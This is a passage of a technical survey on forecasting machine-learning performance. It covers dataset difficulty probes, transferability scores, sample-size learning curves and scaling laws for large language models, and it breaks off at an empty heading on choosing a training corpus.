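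Simple meta-features include the number of examples, the number of classes, the share of the largest class and the correlations between input columns. They are quick to compute but can miss what makes a dataset difficult. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes of similar size and tens of thousands of small images, yet the handwritten digits in MNIST are far easier to classify than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

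Landmarking measures difficulty more directly, by training a few fast algorithms on the dataset or a sample of it and using their scores as meta-features. In this example, the landmarks are a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example.

| | Linear classifier | Nearest neighbour | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past dataset A | 0.91 | 0.74 | Logistic regression |
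| Past dataset B | 0.62 | 0.85 | Support vector machine, nonlinear kernel |
| New dataset | 0.65 | 0.81 | Unknown |

If the two scores are coordinates, the new dataset is 0.05 from B and 0.27 from A, so the rule selects the support vector machine. With hundreds of past datasets, a regression model can replace the search for the closest match. The landmarks have to be much faster to train than the candidates, because otherwise training the candidates would be simpler.

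### A probe network for image datasets

Istrate, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *TAPAS*, apply the same idea to neural networks that classify images. Their landmark is a modest-sized network called a probe, and the method has four steps:

1. Train the probe on the new dataset for ten epochs. Its best accuracy, between 0 and 1, is the dataset's difficulty number, with lower values for harder data.
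2. From a database of finished runs, select those on datasets whose difficulty number is within 0.05 of the new one.
3. Train an accuracy predictor on the selected runs, which takes a few minutes.
4. Predict the accuracy of each candidate from its layers and the difficulty number.

For example, if the probe reaches 0.62 on the new dataset, step 2 keeps the runs from datasets at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.66 and leaves out those from a dataset at 0.75.

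The predictor is a small LSTM that works through a candidate network one layer at a time, starting with the accuracy of random guessing (0.1 for ten classes). At each step, it takes the descriptions of two consecutive layers and the predicted accuracy of the network up to the first, and predicts the accuracy up to the second. Each description covers the layer itself (its type, number of weights, and how it changes the image size and number of channels) and the network so far (its depth, arithmetic operations and memory).

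This design needs the real accuracy of every truncated network as training data. Istrate and colleagues trained each network one layer at a time, which gave them these accuracies with little extra computation.

Istrate and colleagues' database covers 19 datasets: 11 public ones and eight subsets of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They trained 800 random networks on each, or 15,200 in total. To test the method on unfamiliar data, they left out one of the 11 public datasets at a time and predicted the accuracies of the networks trained on it from runs on the other datasets. Adding the difficulty number improved the predictions, and so did restricting the runs to datasets of similar difficulty. They report that, with both changes, the predictor did not do significantly worse than when trained on runs from the same dataset.

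Istrate and colleagues also used the predictor to simulate an earlier evolutionary search, which had taken 256 hours on 250 graphics cards. Their version started with 1,000 single-layer networks. It repeatedly drew two at random, removed the one with the lower predicted accuracy and mutated the other. The search made 20,000 mutations in 400 seconds on one graphics card without training any network. They then trained the three networks with the best predictions, which took six hours. The best reached 93.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network from a second search reached 81.01% on CIFAR-100, about 4 points more than the original search.

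The search was fast, but its CIFAR-10 network was not among the best of its time. Istrate and colleagues cite ENAS, the weight-sharing method, which found a network with 97.11% accuracy in ten hours on one graphics card. That network makes fewer than half as many errors as theirs. They don't say whether the predictor had learned from CIFAR runs before the two searches, so the leave-one-out test is better evidence of how it does on new datasets.

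The probe needs training on every new dataset, and building the database took thousands of trainings, although the paper calls its predictor "train-less". All the runs in the database used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size, on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, so predictions based on them may not hold for other settings or for images in which fine detail matters. The predictor also uses a single number for difficulty, so it can't distinguish between kinds of difficulty. If the probe scores 0.62 on two datasets, the predictor predicts that a given network will reach the same accuracy on both, even if one dataset needs deeper networks and the other has too few images.

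### Choosing a pretrained model

People with a new image dataset often fine-tune a model that someone else has already trained on a large collection. Fine-tuning every candidate model could take a long time, so transferability scores are used to rank them without fine-tuning. Most scoring methods run the new dataset's labelled images through each model once and measure how well the model's outputs or internal features match the labels.

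LEEP, one of the simpler scores, uses a model's predictions over its original classes to predict the new ones. For example, the new task might be to tell wolves from lynxes, with equal numbers of each, using a model trained to distinguish dogs from cats. If the model gives every wolf a 0.9 probability of being a dog and every lynx a 0.1 probability, then the label "dog" implies a 0.9 probability of a wolf, and "cat" implies 0.1. The probability of the right answer for each photo is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. LEEP is the average natural logarithm of this probability, which is −0.20 here. A second model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.52 and a score of −0.65, so it would rank lower.

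LogME calculates the marginal likelihood of the labels given the model's internal features. *LEAD* (2025) argues that such scores describe the model only before fine-tuning, so it estimates how the model's outputs would evolve during fine-tuning.

In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) question whether these scores work at all. They examined the usual test, in which a score is used to predict how 11 pretrained image models will rank by accuracy after fine-tuning. The test compares the predicted and actual rankings using a weighted Kendall's tau, which gives more weight to pairs near the top. The pair of the best and second-best models counts about eight times as much as the pair of the two worst.

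LogME was the best of the six scores tested, with an average of 0.57 over six datasets, and the worst averaged 0.01. A single ranking of the models, based mainly on size and used for every dataset, averaged 0.91. The test includes four ResNets and three DenseNets of different sizes, and the largest ResNet came first on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets. A score could therefore do well just by tracking model size.

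The fixed list doesn't follow size exactly. It alternates between the two families and places DenseNet-201 above ResNet-101, which has more weights. Such an order is easier to choose when the results are already known, so 0.91 is probably higher than a list made in advance would get. More seriously, when Singh and colleagues removed the largest versions and kept one model per family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. The size of a gap between scores also didn't indicate the size of the gap in accuracy. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could mean an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

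*ModelLens* (2026) points out that even one pass per model takes too long when there are tens of thousands of candidates. Some methods avoid these passes by using a written description of the task and each model's results on earlier tasks to choose a model. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) does this for models that match images with text. It evaluates the choice by regret, which is how much worse the chosen model performs than the best candidate, instead of by agreement between rankings. It gives more weight to regret on past tasks whose descriptions resemble the new task's.

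A sensible baseline for choosing among a few dozen models is the largest recent model that fits the available memory and time. Fine-tuning it and two or three alternatives from other families gives measured scores on the new data. A transferability score is useful only if the models it ranks highest perform better than these.

### Extrapolating the sample-size curve

Predicting the value of more data means extending the sample-size curve beyond the data at hand. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 after training on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 examples. The second fourfold increase in data brings half the gain of the first. If that pattern continues, the curve has a floor of 0.08:

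error = 0.08 + 0.12/√(n/1,000)

For the error to fall to 0.09, the second term must shrink to 0.01, so the square root must be 12 and n must be 144,000.

This answer is extremely sensitive to the last measurement:

| Error at 16,000 examples | Floor | Examples needed for an error of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.108 | 0.071 | 71,000 |
| 0.110 | 0.080 | 144,000 |
| 0.112 | 0.088 | About 1 million |
| 0.114 | 0.094 | Impossible |

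With 10,000 test examples, an error rate near 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.003. Test-set sampling alone can therefore change the estimate of how many training examples are needed from 71,000 to a million or more, because the curve is almost flat near its floor and a small change in error corresponds to a huge change in the number of examples. The error forecast is much more stable. At 64,000 examples, the curve through 0.110 predicts 0.095 and the curve through 0.112 predicts 0.099.

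A sample-size curve also takes more work to measure than a training curve. Turan, Tax and colleagues point out that a single run produces a training curve, while a sample-size curve requires separate trainings on different subsets. Doubling the subset size each time keeps the total manageable. Subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 contain 31,000 examples in total, so training once on each takes about twice as long as the largest run alone. Researchers can then repeat the small runs on several random subsets to average out their noise.

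The settings need retuning at each dataset size, because the best ones can depend strongly on the amount of data. If they were tuned only for 1,000 examples, the larger runs would perform worse than they could, and the forecast would be too pessimistic.

### Which formula to fit

The formula in the example is a power law with a floor. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reports that this formula is often the best fit. It gave the best extrapolations in a study of decision trees and logistic regression, and was preferred in a machine translation study with 30 settings.

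Other results differ. In a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, at least one formula fitted well on 86. Of those 86, an exponential curve had the lowest error on 64 and the power law on 13. The study measured only the fit to observed points, so it doesn't show which formula extrapolates better. Formulas with four constants can do better still. In the largest comparison in the review, the MMF and Weibull curves did best when there were enough points to fit them.

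In theory, a learning curve can take more than one shape. If two equally common classes are far apart, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes a mistake only when none of the n training examples come from the test example's class. The chance of that is 2^(−n), which falls exponentially and is below 0.1% at n = 10. When the classes overlap, the error can instead approach a floor, with the gap shrinking as a power of n.

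The performance of deep networks seems to follow power laws over several orders of magnitude of data. But Viering and Loog note that many of the papers reporting this did not compare the power law with other formulas or test how well it fitted, and they consider it only a good candidate. It is safer to fit several formulas to results from the smaller training sets and check which one best predicts the result on the largest.

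A learning curve also describes only one algorithm, and the curves of different algorithms can cross. In a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets, the curves crossed on 15, with logistic regression better on little data and trees better on more. The algorithm that does best on a pilot sample may therefore not be the best one for the full dataset.

### Curves that get worse with more data

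All these formulas assume that more data steadily reduces error. OpenML's *LCDB 1.0*, a database of sample-size curves for 20 algorithms on 246 tabular datasets, seemed to support this, concluding that the large majority of curves were well-behaved.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, repeated the exercise with 32 algorithms, 265 datasets and four times as many training sizes. They counted a curve as ill-behaved if its error rose between any two sizes, or if it bulged above a straight line between two of its points, meaning that the gains grew instead of shrinking. Either change had to be statistically significant over 25 repeated trainings, after correcting for the number of comparisons. About 15% of the curves were ill-behaved, almost twice the previous estimate.

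The rate depends heavily on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% |

In an earlier version of the database, about 5% of curves showed peaking, in which the error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. In linear discriminant analysis, the peak comes when the number of training examples roughly equals the number of input columns. A pilot study with 50 columns could therefore show the error rising between 30 and 50 examples, and researchers might stop collecting data just before it starts to fall. Another 8% of curves showed dipping, in which the error rises and has not recovered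 by the largest training set size.

These shapes are hard to forecast. Yan and colleagues fitted a four-constant power law to the curves, and its typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves with a rise than on the others. Rescaling the input columns rarely removed these shapes, although standardising the columns largely removed them for the multilayer perceptron. All the algorithms ran with fixed settings, so tuning them at each training-set size might make some curves better behaved.

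### Borrowing from other datasets

A few points are too few to fit a formula reliably, but curves from other datasets can supply the missing information. *Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) compares three methods on the first version of the database. The first fits the MMF formula. The second finds the four datasets on which the same algorithm's early curve is most similar after rescaling, and averages their later values. The third is the last-value baseline.

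The borrowed curves worked best when the largest observed size was less than about a tenth to a fifth of the target size. From a single measurement at 16 examples, they predicted accuracy at 4,096 examples to within about 10 points on average. With longer curves, the formula was most accurate.

Mohr and van Rijn distinguish methods that predict a whole curve from those that only decide whether an algorithm will beat a reference score. Kielhöfer got a different result for choosing between two algorithms, which is a task of the second kind. Picking the algorithm that was ahead at the last observed size was more reliable on average than fitting the formula, however short the curve. Small errors in the fitted curves apparently reverse the order of two algorithms more often than the real curves cross.

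Prior-fitted networks, which do well on training curves, have had mixed results on sample-size curves. In *Extrapolating Learning Curves*, Cazacu (2025) retrained LC-PFN on curves from *LCDB 1.1* and compared it with three formulas. A four-constant power law was best overall. LC-PFN came second when given up to half of the curve, but fell behind when given more. Its training curves all had the same length, which may explain part of this. *Context-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* reports better forecasts on the same database from a version that also receives the algorithm's name and its score on the training data.

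Predicting what more data would bring is especially hard in medicine, where researchers often have to plan a study from a few dozen patients. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of extrapolating from pilot data varies, with better results when researchers add similar data from elsewhere.

A forecast can take the shape of the learning curve from a related study and only its level from the pilot, as *Sample size determination via learning-type curves* (2023) proposes. Suppose the related study's accuracy with n patients is 2/√n below its ceiling. If a pilot of 100 patients reaches an accuracy of 0.70, it is 0.20 below its ceiling, which must then be 0.90. The forecast for 2,500 patients is 0.90 − 2/50 = 0.86. The pilot has to determine only one constant, the ceiling, instead of three, but the forecast is wrong if the two curves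 differ in shape.

*In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) tested a similar method on a model that predicts medical outcomes from gene activity. The method learned typical curve shapes from earlier groups of patients, then used pilots of 30 people to forecast how well the model's predictions would correlate with the outcomes in the full study. Over 64 tasks, its forecasts of the correlation had a mean absolute error of 0.180. The last-value baseline, which assumes that the full study will match the pilot, had an error of 0.274. An ordinary least-squares fit that didn't use the earlier patients was barely better, at 0.260. Even the best forecasts are rough, since with an error of about 0.2, a predicted correlation of 0.5 could turn out to be 0.3 or 0.7.

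### Planning data collection

Collecting too much data can waste a lot of work. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, estimate that outlining the cars in 100,000 driving images takes between 170 and 460 days of labelling time. Collecting too little means starting another round, with its own delays and costs. They tested a procedure that plans for several rounds from the start:

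1. Train the model on several subsets of the existing data and record the scores.
2. Fit a formula to the scores and solve it for the number of examples that reaches the target.
3. Collect that many examples, retrain the model and measure its score.
4. If the score is below the target, add the new point to the fit and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

They simulated this on image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), using four formulas. The table shows the results for ImageNet when the procedure starts with 10% of the images. The first column of numbers is the typical error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points. The others show the ratio of data collected to the minimum needed, taking the lowest ratio across the target accuracies. A value below 1 means the procedure missed at least one target.

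| Formula | Accuracy error | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| Logarithm | 17.2 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Arctangent | 3.2 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

The arctangent had by far the smallest error in accuracy, but it could greatly overestimate the data needed. For a target of 67%, which takes about 900,000 images, its estimate was 4.5 million. The other three formulas usually underestimated, and in a single round their estimates could be less than half of the data needed. More rounds helped because each one added a measurement closer to the target.

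Even starting from 600,000 images, all four formulas gave estimates of the data needed that were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images, though they predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 points.

The correction in the last column is to aim slightly above the target. Lucas and colleagues simulated the procedure on CIFAR-10 and found the smallest margin that would have met every target there, then used the same margin on the other datasets. With five rounds and this margin, using the three optimistic formulas meant collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data across all the other datasets and targets.

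With one round, the same kind of correction can make the estimate far too high. On one segmentation task, it took the power law's estimate from 58% of the required data to at least 24 times that amount. This can happen because a slightly lower target error can require much more data. In the earlier example, aiming for an error of 0.087 instead of 0.09 raises the requirement from 144,000 examples to 294,000, and no amount of data would bring the error below 0.08.

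When data can be collected only once, the lowest and highest estimates from several formulas give a rough range for how much is needed. In image classification, the range from eight formulas contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. In 3D object detection, starting with 10% of the data, the range contained it 88% of the time but ran from about half the true requirement to 31 times as much, which is too wide to set a budget.

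The simulations read scores off a curve measured in advance and assume that the model stays the same and that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. A real project often breaks both assumptions. If the first 16,000 images come from one hospital and the next 100,000 from ten others, the old curve describes neither the new training data nor the new patients. For most projects, the practical plan is to collect two to four times the current amount, measure again on a large test set and revise the forecast before committing to the rest. (Large language models need a different analysis, because their developers choose the size of the model and the amount of text together.)

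### A hard dataset or a badly labelled one

A low predicted score doesn't show what is wrong with a dataset. The classes may overlap, so that even a perfect model would make mistakes, or the labels may be wrong. A probe network's score doesn't distinguish these two problems. If someone replaced 30% of the labels in MNIST with random wrong digits, a model that read every digit correctly would score only 70% against those labels. The difficulty number would group this easy dataset with much harder ones that have correct labels, so the predictor would learn from runs on the wrong kind of data.

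The floor of a sample-size curve has the same ambiguity. For a task with two classes, suppose that a share ρ of the test labels is wrong at random and that the model's true error rate is e. The measured error is then

ρ + e(1 − 2ρ)

because the model appears wrong when it is right about a mislabelled example, and appears right when it makes the same mistake as the label. If the measured floor is 0.08 and 5% of the labels are wrong, the true error at the floor is 0.03/0.9, or about 0.033. If none are wrong, it is 0.08. The curve looks the same in both cases, but a target of 0.04 is within reach in the first and not in the second.

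Random labelling mistakes in the training data slow learning, but adding data partly cancels them out, which it doesn't do for consistent mistakes. If annotators always label a certain kind of tumour as harmless, a model trained on more of their labels will learn the same mistake more thoroughly, and the mistake will be scored as correct on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

Checking a sample by hand distinguishes most of these cases. If specialists relabel 500 random test examples and find 25 mistakes, about 5% of the labels are wrong, give or take 2 points. Correcting the test labels then gives a more accurate error rate without any new training. If the specialists disagree on many examples, the inputs probably don't contain enough information, and sharper images or more measurements will help more than more examples of the same kind. If they agree with one another and with the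 labels, the limit may lie in the model, and measuring a second model's curve on the same data will show whether that model has a lower floor.

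## Forecasting large language models and choosing their training data from small runs

The developer of a very large language model usually has enough compute for only one full-size run, so there are no competing runs to stop early and no finished runs of the same size to learn from. By the time the run's own training curve is long enough to extrapolate, the run has already used much of the compute. Developers therefore have to rely on much smaller models, trained in the same way before the large run starts, to forecast the large model's scores and choose its training text.

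### From size and data to loss

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. The most widely used scaling law for this loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the five constants to the results of small runs. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text. If N is fixed, the formula becomes an ordinary sample-size curve with a floor of E + A/N^α.

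Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. If the developer chooses the best balance of model size and text for each budget, the gap between the loss and E shrinks as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, for example, the exponent is 0.15, and halving the gap takes about 100 times as much compute.

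Several earlier studies found such laws unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute most of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With four hyperparameter configurations per size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few configurations work well for them. Only 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search still takes little compute compared with training a large model. When N and D grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute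 as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Extrapolating much further is risky even with good tuning. When the same researchers fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the estimates of E varied widely. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently. The fits predicted that the design that did worse in the measured range would eventually overtake the other if each had its own E, but never if they shared one.

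### From loss to accuracy

Developers usually want to know benchmark scores as well as the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predict accuracy in two steps. They first apply the formula above to a task loss, the negative log-likelihood of a question's correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They then convert the task loss to accuracy with an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

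accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets the steepness.

In this example with invented constants, small runs give a task loss of 0.55 + 0.15/N^0.3 + 0.40/D^0.3, with N in billions of parameters and D in billions of tokens. The benchmark has four answer choices, and the second fit gives b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.70.

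| Parameters | Tokens | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.065 | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.764 | 51% |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.667 | 69% |

The last row is the forecast for the large model. If the first step had overestimated that model's loss by 3%, or 0.02, the forecast would have been 65%. The same 0.02 error would change the smallest model's accuracy by less than half a point, because that model is on the flat part of the curve. A fit can therefore match the small models closely and still miss the large one by several points.

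### Developers' forecasts of their own models

In 2023, OpenAI described predictable scaling as a large focus of its GPT-4 project. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, the company wanted to forecast capabilities as well as the loss, to help with decisions about safety and deployment. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 developers used a two-step forecast for one benchmark of science questions, ARC-Challenge.

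Bhagia and colleagues, several of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested their method on eight benchmarks with the institute's OLMo 2 models. The two target models had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. The "ladder" of small models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four amounts of text. The smallest amount was 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute, and the largest was ten times that. These 16 runs used less than 1% of the compute needed to train both target models combined.

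The forecasts were within 2 points of the true accuracy for both targets on four benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts were about 17% below the true accuracy for both models because the first step overestimated the task loss. Predicting accuracy from N and D without first predicting the task loss gave average errors of more than 30 points.

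This was at least partly a test on a model that already existed. The 7-billion-parameter run had stopped before the end of its learning-rate schedule, so the researchers trained it on another 50 billion tokens to make it comparable with the ladder. They also left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because their scores were noisy. Across ten benchmarks including those two, the noise in the task loss over a small model's last ten checkpoints correlated at 0.82 with the error in the accuracy forecast. A developer can measure this noise before the large run and give less weight to forecasts for the noisiest benchmarks.

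### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Accuracy often counts a solution only if every step is right. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it solves the whole problem about 0.1% of the time. At 0.7 per step the success rate is 3%, and at 0.9 it is 35%. Steady improvement on the individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

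Multiple-choice scoring adds another difficulty, because the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It is right if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5, even though its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. A larger model might raise the correct answer to 0.45 and still be wrong because the other answer has a higher probability.

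Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability each scoring step removes, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the compute used to train a model and its score. When the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer, this correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the choices cut that share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered it further. Averaging over many questions doesn't fully restore predictability, because gains and losses in the probability of wrong answers don't cancel out across questions.

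Small models may also score no better than chance. With four choices and 1,000 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a real improvement from 25% to 26% can't be distinguished from noise. The answer format also matters. In the work on OLMo 2, the model's answer was whichever answer text had the lowest loss, which gives a usable signal even for small models. Bhagia and colleagues found that models need several billion parameters to reliably answer by naming a letter from a printed list of choices.

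### How often the fits fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good fits between loss and performance. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) followed a smooth curve that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

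The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general failure rate. The earlier study found that averages over dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than single tasks. Some failures come from the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies and found clearly different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in one study but not in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A published fit for the same benchmark is therefore weak evidence, and developers need to check the trend with their own models and test format.

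### Learning the curves from other models

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the fixed formula with a trained transformer, NeuNeu. It predicts a range of likely future accuracies from a run's accuracies so far, the amounts of compute between them, and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. These probabilities contain more information than the average loss, which can be the same for a model that is mediocre on every token and one that is excellent on most but terrible on a few.

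Hu and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public runs, each scored on 66 tasks. They tested it on new seeds, a training corpus it had not seen, and other model families with up to 12 billion parameters. From the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu predicted later accuracies with a mean absolute error of 1.99 points. Logistic laws had an error of 3.56 points, although they received the true future loss. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Its 80% ranges contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time.

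Most of the improvement came from using accuracies from the start of the run, which the logistic laws did not use. A version of NeuNeu that received only these early accuracies achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. The comparison has no baseline that simply repeats the latest accuracy, so it is unclear how much NeuNeu improves on that. The developer has to complete a fifth of the run to get a forecast, so NeuNeu can help decide whether to continue a large run but not whether to start it.

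### Giving small models hints

Hinted scaling laws address benchmarks on which every small model scores near zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make each problem easier by an adjustable amount, H. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words masked. A third, logit mixing, combines the model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. They then fit one law to compute and hints together:

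accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the training compute, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is the score of models too weak to make progress, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8, a hint of 0.25 has the same effect as ten times more compute, so a small model with the right hint can stand in for a larger model without one.

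The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. A law with logit mixing, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the same models missed by 13 points, and by 12 even when it included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. When Delphi's developers forecast the largest model's accuracy, all their smaller models scored at chance, so they fitted the step from loss to accuracy on models from outside the series.

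The researchers also averaged the forecasts from the first two hinting methods, without logit mixing, and tested the result on five combinations of model family and benchmark. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary fit. The choice of combinations favours hints, because the researchers left out cases in which all the models scored zero or all scored above zero. The ordinary fit was also a weak baseline. One such fit, based on only two models, predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The hinted forecasts also need several seeds. For logit mixing on Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points with extra seeds and 10.2 with the original runs alone. The method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem, which may be hard to get for the most difficult benchmarks.

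### Using expert solutions and fewer questions

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many steps of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) through the candidate model and record how well it predicts each token. If the expert's next four tokens rank first, third, first and second among the model's predictions, its top-1 accuracy is 0.5. Weighting can emphasise the difficult tokens. If the two missed tokens are rare and weighted 0.9 each, and the other two are common and weighted 0.1 each, the weighted accuracy falls to 0.1. Ten such measures and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics from a single pass over each solution.

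Patel and colleagues combined these metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, leaving out two benchmarks each time they fitted the combination. The average Spearman correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. The best single metric chosen in the same way reached 0.54, so the method requires some models with known scores on related tasks. In a separate test on training runs, the proxy metrics roughly halved the error in forecasts of accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute.

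Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, instead reduce the work of scoring the small models. They borrow item response theory from the design of exams for people. Each model has an ability θ, which rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each question has a difficulty z and a constant d that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is σ(d(θ − z)).

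Suppose a model has an ability of 0, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to it, and d is 1. Two tenfold increases raise the chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 from 50% to 73% and then 88%. On a question of difficulty 3, the chance rises from 5% to 12% and then 27%. The benchmark score is the average over all its questions, so the law can forecast a score even when most questions are still too hard.

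Truong and colleagues fitted the method to 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They report that once the difficulties are known, 50 questions per benchmark are enough for a reliable scaling law. This reduces the testing needed, but the developer still has to train the small models. The formula assumes that a more able model does better on every question with a positive d, so it doesn't suit tasks on which larger models do worse.

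### Laws fitted across public models

A developer without its own ladder can use the thousands of models that others have released. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues did this by fitting a shared measure of capability to public models' benchmark scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fit an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of models' scores at each level of compute, measured after any further training by the models' developers. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

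They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models kept exceeding the curve because better training methods had raised scores at the same level of compute. These tests covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so they show that the curve stays valid for some months on some tasks, but not that it can forecast a model larger than any in the data.

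### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied whether pretraining predicts the result. To keep the experiments small, they trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of chess games, then on examples of reasoning about chess moves, and finally with rewards for solving puzzles. They describe the last stage with a straight line:

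R(C) = R_ref + B(log₁₀C − log₁₀C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. If R_ref is 0.30 and B is 0.08, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the score to 0.46.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The slope B grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so models with more pretraining improved faster. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The straight line only approximates the early part of an S-shaped curve, so it will overestimate the gains from very long training. The evidence comes from small models with a single kind of reward, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements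 before relying on the line for a general-purpose model.

### Choosing a training corpus

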